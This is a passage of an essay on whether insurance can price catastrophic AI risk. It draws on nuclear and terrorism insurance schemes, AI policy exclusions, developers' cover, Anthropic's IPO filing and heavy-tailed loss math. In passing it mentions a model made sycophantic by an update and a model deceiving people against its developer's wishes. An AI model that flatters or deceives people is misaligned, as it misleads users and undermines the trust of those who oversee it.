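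Developers have made the most progress in publishing failures. Anthropic named the winners of the 2025 challenge and showed how many participants had passed each question, and it later disclosed the two narrow successes against the Fable 5 safeguards. There are good reasons to keep the methods secret, particularly in biology, but they don't apply to the number of entrants, the hours they spent or the number who succeeded. OpenAI could publish those figures for its biology bounties without revealing any prompts. It could also promise to do so before each contest begins, when it doesn't yet know whether the figures will be flattering.

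## Nuclear power's compulsory insurance

AI developers choose whether to offer a bounty and on what terms, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires companies that run nuclear reactors in the United States to carry insurance for the harm an accident could do to the public. The Act is the closest precedent for forcing a company to insure against a catastrophe it might cause, and Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, is one of several writers who propose adapting it for AI developers.

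Most utilities had refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers could offer far too little coverage for a bad accident. Congress required operators to buy private insurance, promised that the government would cover losses above that amount up to a limit, and capped the liability of everyone in the industry at the same limit.

The Act also channels liability to the operator. If a supplier's faulty pump causes an accident, the operator's insurance pays, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers can therefore examine the whole risk in one place, which should make it easier to price.

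### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, describes the current arrangements in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). The owners of each site pay a yearly premium for $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

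Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Private insurers pay the first $500 million. The operators of 95 reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion, which comes to about $47 million per reactor. A company that owns ten reactors owes about $470 million, even if none of them was involved in the accident. Operators pay in yearly installments, according to the American Nuclear Society.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), private insurers and operators would pay at most $15.5 billion. A court can add a 5% surcharge, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress has committed to decide whether more relief is needed, but it has not promised to pay.

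The scheme's one serious test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some families returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The scheme compensated people well, but the accident used only about half of the private cover and none of the operators' shared money.

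### Does the premium follow the risk?

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers, sells all the private liability cover. Its average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Engineers inspect each site and give it a rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports on the plants. They also correlate with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators set up after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. INPO generally keeps its index private, so the correlation is decent evidence that the insurers' engineers can judge how safe a plant is.

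The premium gives an outsider only a rough estimate of the chance of an accident. An annual premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover is 0.22%. If the premium covered only expected losses and every accident used up the whole policy, it would imply one such accident per site every 455 years. Insurers also charge extra for bearing risk. If the premium were 2 to 5 times expected losses, as is usual for catastrophe bonds, the interval would be about 900 to 2,300 years. Part of the premium also covers smaller claims, so the implied rate of big accidents is lower still.

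Trout describes a 1981 study that made a more careful estimate of this kind. It concluded that insurers were pricing reactors as if serious damage to the core, the part that holds the fuel, happened about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report of 1975, the leading government study of the time, had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

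This study is about the best evidence that a price on a rare technological disaster has been more accurate than the official experts, but it is weaker than it looks. It came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident that cast doubt on the official estimate. Unless the study removed the whole risk load, the markup insurers charge for bearing risk, some of their apparent pessimism was just that markup.

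The government priced its own coverage much more crudely. In return for promising to cover losses above the private insurance, it charged each plant a fee equal to the plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller reactor, but not by training staff better, fixing valves sooner or doing anything else to make the plant safer.

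For large commercial reactors, the operators' shared payments have since replaced that federal promise. Operators pay nothing until an accident happens, and then they owe the same amount for every reactor, whatever its safety record. So about $15 billion of the $15.5 billion in coverage has no advance price that could indicate a reactor's risk. Outsiders can see a premium only for the first $500 million, and the NRC publishes it as an average across sites.

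### What the cap is worth to the industry

Because the Act caps operators' liability, others bear the cost of an accident above the cap. Economists have tried to estimate what operators would have to pay each year to insure the excess, and they treat that amount as a hidden subsidy.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used premiums for the first $160 million of cover to gauge the risk of smaller accidents, and the NRC's estimate of the probability of the worst possible one. From these they estimated the probability of every size of loss, using a log-logistic curve, which has only two parameters and so can be fixed by two facts. The area under the curve above the liability limit, then $560 million, gives the expected loss that operators did not have to cover. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year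 before 1982. Amendments in 1988 raised the limit to about $7 billion, which left operators responsible for much more of the damage.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on Dubin and Rothwell's paper of the same title, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, argued that the two had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting the mistake would reduce the $60 million estimate to between $6 million and $15 million.

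Official estimates differ even more. The NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites a 1975 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and a later one by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 (2001 dollars) | Estimated cost of extra insurance, from premiums at the time |
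| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million | Curve fitted to premiums and the NRC's worst case |
| The same, after Heyes and Liston-Heyes' correction | $6 million to $15 million | The same curve, with the contracts read differently |
| Energy Information Administration | Nearly $30 million | $3.05 billion a year (1991 dollars), spread over the hundred or so reactors |

The largest estimate is more than 150 times the smallest, and inflation explains only a little of the gap. Most of it comes from how each estimate treats accidents far larger than any that insurers have paid for. Premiums provide very little information about such accidents, so each estimate depends on the curve or assumption used to extrapolate from premiums.

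Dividing the yearly subsidy per reactor by the rate of serious core damage gives a rough estimate of the average harm each accident does above the limit. If such accidents happen once in 400 reactor-years, a subsidy of $60 million a year implies $24 billion per accident. At the Rasmussen Report's rate of once in 20,000, the same subsidy implies $1.2 trillion, which is hard to believe. The corrected range of $6 million to $15 million implies $2.4 billion to $6 billion at the higher accident rate, which seems much more reasonable.

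Rothwell later concluded that the Act had involved no direct subsidy. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, that without the Act an operator would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damages were larger. The victims of a very bad accident would then probably receive less than the $16 billion or so that the Act now guarantees them.

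The disagreement is about what to compare the Act with. If operators would otherwise have had to insure every dollar of possible harm, the cap is a subsidy, perhaps a big one. The subsidy is much smaller when compared with ordinary bankruptcy law, and the Act may even leave victims better off, because operators already couldn't have paid all the damages from the worst accidents. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only full insurance would have produced a price for the whole risk.

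### The operators' mutual

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that a company might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own wrecked plant. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for this cleanup at every reactor site. The only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the plant operators.

Operators therefore carry at least twice as much insurance for their own sites as for their neighbors. Koplow points out in *Nuclear Power*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that operators can get far more cover for plant damage and lost business than the industry says it can get for harm to the public. This is some evidence that insurers could cover more public harm than they do. But the gap may also exist because damage to a plant can't exceed the cost of cleaning it up and replacing it, whereas harm to the public has no such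 ceiling.

NEIL's owners pay for one another's accidents, and they can check on one another through INPO, which sends experienced people from other companies to each plant. NEIL reportedly makes INPO membership a condition of insurance and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Outsiders would learn a lot from those premiums about which plants are risky, but the ratings behind them are private.

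Outside insurers also take on some of this risk. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* explains that its members can join a pool that reinsures part of NEIL's property cover for the whole American fleet. So at least some companies that don't own plants have to find NEIL's judgment about the plants persuasive.

### What made reactors safer

Nuclear operators are unlikely to have become more careful to save on premiums, because premiums are small compared with revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day. The average liability premium for a whole site is about $1.5 million a year, less than two days' revenue from that one reactor. A 25% surcharge for poor safety would equal about nine hours' revenue. Operators have a far stronger reason to avoid a week's unplanned shutdown, which would cost them more than four years of premiums.

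The shared payments are a weak incentive. An operator could owe $158 million per reactor for an accident at somebody else's plant, but the chance is small. If an accident big enough to require the full payment happened somewhere in the country once in 1,000 years, the expected cost would be $158,000 per reactor per year, which is less than the premium. The payments do even less to discourage an operator from causing an accident itself. In the $5 billion example, a one-reactor company that caused the accident would pay about 1% of the damage, the same as a one-reactor company that had no part in it.

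Operators shared this debt, but the greater danger they shared was that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They responded by creating INPO, through which they could press weak plants to improve.

Insurance probably did help in another way. American Nuclear Insurers and NEIL are each the only seller of cover that an operator must have, so a refusal to insure a plant would threaten its right to run. That threat gets an insurer's inspectors more attention than they would get if the insurer could only raise the premium by a few hundred thousand dollars. Competition would weaken the threat, since an operator could look for a less demanding insurer. Trout argues for a single specialized insurer partly for reasons like these, and he notes that the insurers' monopoly also lets them spread a big loss over many years of future premiums.

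Nobody has a clean test of any of this. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island at about the same time as the operators set up INPO and NEIL, and operators were learning from experience anyway. The Gujarat experiment compared plants under the new auditing system with similar plants outside it, but every American reactor had the same regulator and insurers and belonged to the same frightened industry. Inspection and shared danger seem to me a better explanation than the premium, mainly because the premium was so small, but I can't tell from the evidence how much each of them, or the NRC, contributed.

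### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered businesses against terrorism without charging for it. Trout notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and prompted no great change. The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Chicago's O'Hare Airport could still get some cover, but paid over 275 times as much per dollar of it.

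The price of terrorism insurance suggested no risk in August 2001 and an enormous risk a few months later. It rose because insurers had ignored the risk and then became frightened and short of money, not because terrorists had become hundreds of times more dangerous.

Property developers and lenders could not easily go ahead with large buildings that nobody would insure against terrorism, so in 2002 Congress created a federal backstop. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays part of their losses if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack. Each insurer first bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, provided the industry's losses pass $200 million. It stops paying once losses reach $100 billion in a year.

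If an insurer with $2 billion of eligible premiums loses $1 billion in an attack, it bears the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $600 million, for a total of $520 million, and the government pays the other $480 million. Insurers pay no premium for this protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018), in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*, describe it as free up-front protection.

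Unless the insurers' own payments reach a threshold, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury has to recover 140% of the money that falls under this rule through a surcharge on commercial policies. Every insurer's commercial customers pay the surcharge, including those who bought no terrorism cover. An insurer that took on too much risk in one place pays no more than a careful one.

That invites moral hazard. Once our insurer has passed its first $400 million, another $100 million building destroyed in the same attack costs it only $20 million, so it has less reason to avoid insuring a whole neighborhood. In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared terrorism cover with ordinary property cover, which has no such backstop, and found that insurers were much less diversified in terrorism. They call this "tentative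 evidence for moral hazard". It is tentative because the customers who most want terrorism cover may be concentrated in fewer places, in which case insurers would look undiversified even without the government's help.

The backstop has also made the price of terrorism cover a poorer guide to the risk of an attack. About 31% of insurers still charge nothing extra for terrorism cover when they include it in a broader policy. Where they do charge, it comes to about 2.6% of the policy's premium. The broker Aon told the Treasury that the program had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80%. Brokers like the program, so Aon may have overstated its effect, but a fall that large would mostly reflect who pays for a large attack, not how likely one is.

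Charges do vary by state and industry, and owners of unusually exposed properties often buy separate terrorism policies that cost more. An outsider could learn from these differences which kinds of building insurers worry about, but not how much they worry about a catastrophe.

The terrorism and nuclear schemes both collect money from a whole industry after a disaster, but they probably affect behavior very differently. Nuclear operators are few, run similar plants, and can send inspectors to the weak ones. Millions of customers would pay the terrorism surcharge. They have no way to check which insurers are reckless, and most have probably never heard of the surcharge.

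The backstop has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from Rep. Mike Flood's office, so nobody knows how it would perform. It expires at the end of 2027. APPA (2026), the public power companies' association, reported that the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034. A coalition of businesses that buy this insurance told the Treasury that when earlier renewals ran late, insurers added clauses to their policies that would cancel terrorism cover if the program lapsed. An outsider probably learns more about how insurers see the risk from those clauses than from the 2.6%.

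## Insurance for AI companies in 2026

Before 2001 American insurers covered terrorism without charging for it, and many now cover AI in the same way. Most businesses have standard policies for injuries, professional mistakes, cyberattacks and copyright disputes. Insurers mostly wrote these policies before generative AI was in wide use, but the policies are generally thought to cover it. If an architect's AI tool miscalculates the load on a balcony, the architect's professional liability policy would probably pay, although the insurer did not consider AI when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

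Insurers do not charge separately for silent cover, so the premiums on these policies do not reflect how risky AI is.

### Taking AI out of ordinary policies

Insurers now want to be able to exclude AI from these policies, and in the United States they usually need a state regulator's approval to change the wording. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the first large insurers to ask, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. Read literally, this could leave a delivery company without cover if its driver hit a cyclist while following directions from an AI route planner. The word "alleged" might let the insurer refuse the claim even if the AI had nothing to do with the crash.

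CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval can choose whether to exclude AI, and CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals.

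It is hard to infer how much loss an insurer expects from AI from the fact that it excludes AI. Suppose one insurer thinks AI adds $5,000 a year to the expected loss on a typical policy. A second thinks it adds about $50 but would have to spend more than that to check that estimate. A third has no estimate, but its reinsurer refuses to cover AI. All three would file the same exclusion. The 80% figure is even less useful, since it measures how regulators respond to insurers.

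Insurers do have reason to worry about lawsuits over generative AI. According to Testudo Global data cited by CSIS, such lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But Testudo sells AI insurance, there were few such lawsuits in 2021, and many of the new ones may fail. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how much insurers will have to pay.

CSIS fears that businesses will stop using AI if they can't insure it. Its best example is the Western sanctions of 2012, which cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell sharply, because nearly all major oil ports refuse ships without that insurance. But insurers removed cyber incidents from standard policies more than a decade ago, and companies kept using computers. AI looks more like the cyber case, unless customers start to demand proof of AI cover, as ports demand proof of cover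 for oil spills.

### Policies that cover AI by name

A few insurers sell cover that explicitly mentions AI. CFC, a specialist insurer, added such cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgage applications. Beazley, the sponsor of the cyber bonds, asks applicants how they manage AI before it will cover them. CSIS also lists three smaller specialists: Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

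These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI or build tools on top of someone else's model. They pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for a clinic whose scheduling assistant loses some appointments, but very little for a bank whose AI agent misprices thousands of loans.

Businesses need this cover partly because their contracts with AI vendors leave them with most of the loss. Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for an AI customer-service agent, and the agent's bad advice leads to $10 million in claims against the retailer. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the vendor pays $200,000 and the retailer must cover the other $9.8 million. The retailer's insurer might pay that under an old policy that doesn't mention AI or a new one that expressly covers it, but if the policy excludes AI, the retailer would have to pay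 it all.

The price of the retailer's cover would therefore reflect the risks of AI customer service in shops much more than the chance that the underlying model helps somebody build a weapon. The policy would pay at most $50 million, and the weapon's victims would probably sue the model's developer.

### Pricing without loss records

A car insurer can look up how often 30-year-old drivers crashed last year. AI insurers have few past claims, and those involve earlier models. They try to make up for this with tests of the AI, questions to the customer and audits.

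Tests work best for a narrow tool that makes frequent, checkable mistakes. Suppose an insurer promises to pay a lender if a mortgage-screening tool gets more than 3% of applications wrong in a year. The insurer runs the tool on 10,000 old applications with known outcomes, and the tool gets 2% wrong. If the lender handles 50,000 applications next year and they resemble the old ones, bad luck alone would almost never push the error rate above 2.5%.

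Most of the risk comes from things the test can't measure. Interest rates could jump and bring in a different kind of borrower, or the tool's maker could replace the model inside it. The insurer can cancel the cover if the model changes, but it still has to guess how often changes in the mortgage market will make the tool fail, and the premium depends mostly on that guess.

Rare, expensive failures are much harder to price. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to a business whose AI agent has a million conversations a year, where each serious failure would cost $50,000.

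| Tests passed with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Highest yearly loss still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $150 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $15 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $1.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | $150,000 |

An insurer that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can't tell whether it should expect to lose nothing or $15 million a year. A hundred times as many tests would remove most of that uncertainty if the test conversations were like the real ones. They probably wouldn't be if some customers were trying to trick the agent.

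Questionnaires are much cheaper, but they rely on the applicant's own answers. An insurer may refuse to pay a later claim if the applicant lied, but that is a reason for honesty only for applicants who expect to make a claim. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most basic obstacle in the market. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist, so they are badly placed to resist adverse selection.

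Cyber insurers had the same trouble in the 2010s. According to Semafor, they lacked a loss history and lost a great deal of money, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built models from the data. CSIS adds that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify what customers told them. So cyber insurers learned to price risk mostly by paying claims. Insurers may be able to learn to price bad chatbot refunds this way, but not catastrophes.

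CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to check companies' AI controls against published standards, and that the federal government collect reports of AI incidents, as it does for aviation. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays the checkers would matter a lot. Unlike a customer that hires an auditor to get a lower premium, an insurer that hires its own auditor has a good reason to want the truth, since it pays if the audit is wrong.

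Some advocates of pricing AI risk this way have a commercial interest in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the main blueprint of 2026, lists Trout and other employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among its authors. The company would gain if customers came to see audited insurance as essential.

### Cover for the developers themselves

Companies that build frontier models have a harder time finding cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. A person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed it was far too little for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI faced.

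Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the newspaper that insurers "don’t yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Aon is a broker and earns money by arranging insurance, so it would presumably have sold OpenAI more if it could. At the limits that specialist insurers offer, a developer would need six to twelve policies to reach even $300 million in coverage.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself* puts the company's value at $852 billion. Its reported insurance cover comes to at most 35 cents for every $1,000 of that value. OpenAI filed the papers for its share sale confidentially, so it has not had to publish a list of risks or describe its insurance. In June 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in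 a quarter. The lack of debt is only partly reassuring, because contracts to rent computing power for years usually aren't counted as debt but still have to be paid.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Companies must disclose their main business risks to investors, and Anthropic listed the risk that it can't insure itself properly.

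Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

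Insurers without enough capacity might know how dangerous a model is but not have the money to cover it. If they lack expertise, they might sell cover anyway, but their price would be weak evidence of the danger because they would be guessing. Anthropic knows its own models better than any insurer does, so its doubts about insurers' expertise deserve some attention.

There is good reason not to read too much into the warning. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, while listing one more has almost no downside, so lawyers tend to include everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic also lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" beside the usual warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who worries a great deal about AI, instead thinks Anthropic played down the danger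 to sound like a normal company.

Both pressures are real, and an outsider can't tell which was stronger. The cyber chief of the insurer Liberty calls Anthropic's IPO warning about catastrophe risk a signal (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*). It may be one, but Anthropic could have written the same warning whether it put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 50 or one in 50,000.

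### The $1.5 billion settlement

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the whole amount. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

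Copyright liability was a much easier risk to insure than a catastrophe, because copyright law is old, the authors were identifiable, and the court could put a price on each book. If insurers left Anthropic to pay much of that bill, they would probably leave it to pay nearly all of the far larger and less familiar costs of a catastrophe.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses. CSIS says that AI vendors generally cap their liability and leave the rest to customers. Both can be true if a developer promises to pay certain kinds of claim in full and caps everything else. A developer that gives an uncapped indemnity is acting as its customer's insurer, but the customer doesn't pay a separate premium from which anyone could estimate the risk.

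### Why a rich developer would buy insurance

Anthropic could pay several settlements of this size. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement was a little over 1% of the remaining money, which would earn that amount in about 15 weeks at 4% annual interest.

Anthropic then raised more by selling shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the planned number of new shares as about 801 million, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives the final price as $83 a share. The sale would bring in about $66 billion before fees and leave Anthropic with nearly $200 billion.

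The cover on sale is poor value for a company with that much cash. Suppose Anthropic could buy a $300 million policy with an expected loss of 1%, or $3 million, a year, and the premium were four times the expected loss. It would pay $12 million a year, $9 million of it risk load, to avoid a loss equal to 0.15% of its cash. Its shareholders would be better off if it kept the premium and paid the occasional claim. They would have more use for cover against a $50 billion loss, but nobody sells a policy of that size. The company is judgment-proof for losses above about $200 billion, so covering those would be worth nothing to shareholders.

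The $200 billion also overstates what victims could collect, because Anthropic has promised large sums to its suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, which may be a narrower count of the same commitments.

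Suppose an accident bankrupts the company, leaving victims with valid claims of $600 billion and suppliers with claims of $400 billion for broken contracts. If all claims ranked equally and only the $200 billion in cash were left, everyone would get 20 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $120 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would receive the whole $200 billion.

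Developers have other reasons to buy insurance. Many business customers refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it is insured, which would make a modest policy worth having even at a bad price. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues the people in charge. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for this are rising. But the cost of this insurance is a poor measure of the danger from the models, since companies about to go public usually pay more for it, whatever they make.

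Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its shareholders. The directors could therefore justify buying insurance mainly to benefit possible victims. A law could require every developer to buy such insurance.

### What the market reveals today

Many insurers would rather not cover AI. A few will cover it up to about $50 million, and OpenAI could get a few hundred million dollars of coverage at most. The premiums are private, so outsiders can't use them to estimate expected losses.

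Coverage limits are the closest thing to a public measure of insurers' confidence. An insurer that offers $50 million is willing to lose that much on one customer, and it would be mildly good news if the same insurer offered $200 million after a year of testing. But limits also depend on the insurer's size and how much cheap reinsurance it can buy, and governments can influence them too. CSIS reports that China recently announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable for businesses. If a premium is low because of government policy, the low price is not evidence that the AI is safe.

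Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November. Investors would lose heavily in a catastrophe, so the share price must include some allowance for one, but that allowance is hard to isolate. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue disappointed people, prediction markets marked the company down by about 4%, Mowshowitz reports. If investors value a company at 20 times a steady yearly profit, learning of an extra 0.2% yearly chance that a disaster will wipe it out would also lower its value by about 4%. An outsider who saw only the price fall couldn't tell whether the cause was a slow quarter or a newly discovered danger.

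## Losses too large for anyone to insure

Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. To decide whether private insurers can cover a risk, the industry still uses nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI. According to CSIS, AI failed three outright: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know.

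That assessment mostly concerned businesses that use AI. A catastrophe caused by a model is harder to insure because each of the usual conditions for insurance is difficult to meet.

### Five conditions

Before covering a risk, insurers generally want many independent customers, accidental losses with a definite cause, a chance of loss they can calculate and a premium customers can afford.

An insurer can promise more than it holds when its customers' losses are independent. If it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, it expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are unrelated, it will hardly ever see more than 130, so $130 million is enough for almost any year. If instead all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% yearly chance that the model fails for everyone, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it owes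 $10 billion in the year of the failure.

Most businesses that deploy AI depend on one of three providers, so much of AI's risk comes from shared models, where one failure could cause many claims at once. Trout and colleagues list other causes of simultaneous claims, such as a court ruling that widened developers' liability and so raised insurers' costs on thousands of policies. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

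They also see reason for optimism, because each provider runs several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. But a backup doesn't help when the danger comes from a model that works well. For example, Claude Mythos Preview raised the risk of hacking even for companies that had never used it.

A loss can be accidental for one party and deliberate for another. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, the harm is still accidental for the developer, so a policy could reasonably cover the developer. Harm from a model that deceives people against its developer's wishes is harder to classify, and Trout and colleagues think traditional policies don't deal with such cases adequately. Some harm also results from a developer's own decisions. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew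 the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic. An insurer could argue that any resulting losses were not accidental.

The cause of a loss may be unclear too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that people can describe the same AI loss as a cyberattack, a professional mistake or a crime, each of which falls under a different policy. An engineered virus might spread for months before anyone suspected that a model had helped make it.

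The chance and cost of AI losses are hard to calculate. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's false promise, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Their average would be a poor guide to the next claim, and an AI catastrophe has no earlier examples to average.

To insure a $1 trillion loss, someone would need to have $1 trillion available to pay the claim, which is about 15 times the size of the whole catastrophe bond market. The premium itself might be affordable. If the yearly chance of the loss is 0.2%, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, so an insurer charging four times that would want $8 billion a year. Anthropic, with nearly $200 billion after its share sale, could pay that for a while.

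Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and virtually none above that. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $150 billion including lost economic output, so an AI disaster on that scale would exceed that limit. For losses above it, they look mainly to governments.

### What a cap leaves out

Any policy or bond a developer could buy would therefore have a cap, and its price would reflect only losses up to that cap. How much of the risk this leaves out depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger.

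The Pareto distribution is a common way to describe large losses. It gives the chance that a loss exceeds x as (L0/x)^a, where L0 is the smallest loss the distribution covers and a is the tail index. If a is 2, losses above $10 billion are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 billion. If a is 1, they are a tenth as common.

When a is above 1, the average loss is a × L0/(a − 1). The average amount above a cap M comes from adding up the chances of exceeding every amount beyond it, which gives L0^a × M^(1 − a)/(a − 1). Dividing this by the average loss gives the share of expected loss that the cap leaves out:

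(L0/M)^(a − 1)/a

The table takes L0 as $100 million. The $500 million cap matches the pool that AI Frontiers thinks five developers could support at first.

| Cap | Share left out if a = 2 | If a = 1.5 | If a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | 30% | 77% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 7% | 57% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 49% |

A $10 billion policy covers nearly all the expected loss if a is 2, but less than half if a is 1.1. If a is 1.1, even a $50 billion policy would leave almost half the expected loss uncovered.

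If the tail exponent a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Real losses have some limit, so in practice the average depends heavily on the largest loss assumed possible. With a at 0.8, the average is about $7.5 billion if losses are capped at $100 trillion, and about $12 billion if they are capped at $1,000 trillion. Selling more policies does not solve the problem when the tail is this heavy, because a single loss can exceed all the money the insurer has collected from its other customers.

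Nobody can yet estimate the tail exponent, a, for AI losses, which is lower when extreme losses are more likely. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly twice a divided by the square root of the number of losses, so an estimate of 1.5 from ten losses would be consistent with anything from about 0.6 to 2.4. At the low end of that range the average loss is infinite, while at the high end very large losses are so rare that the cap hardly matters. Among the AI losses that CSIS lists, only the copyright settlement is a payment of more than $100 million, and it is weak evidence about losses from biological weapons.

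Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too big for anyone to compensate. If compensation stops at $10 billion, his claim implies that a is below about 1.12 on this curve. He could be right, but this is a judgment about what AI might do, and loss records can't settle it.

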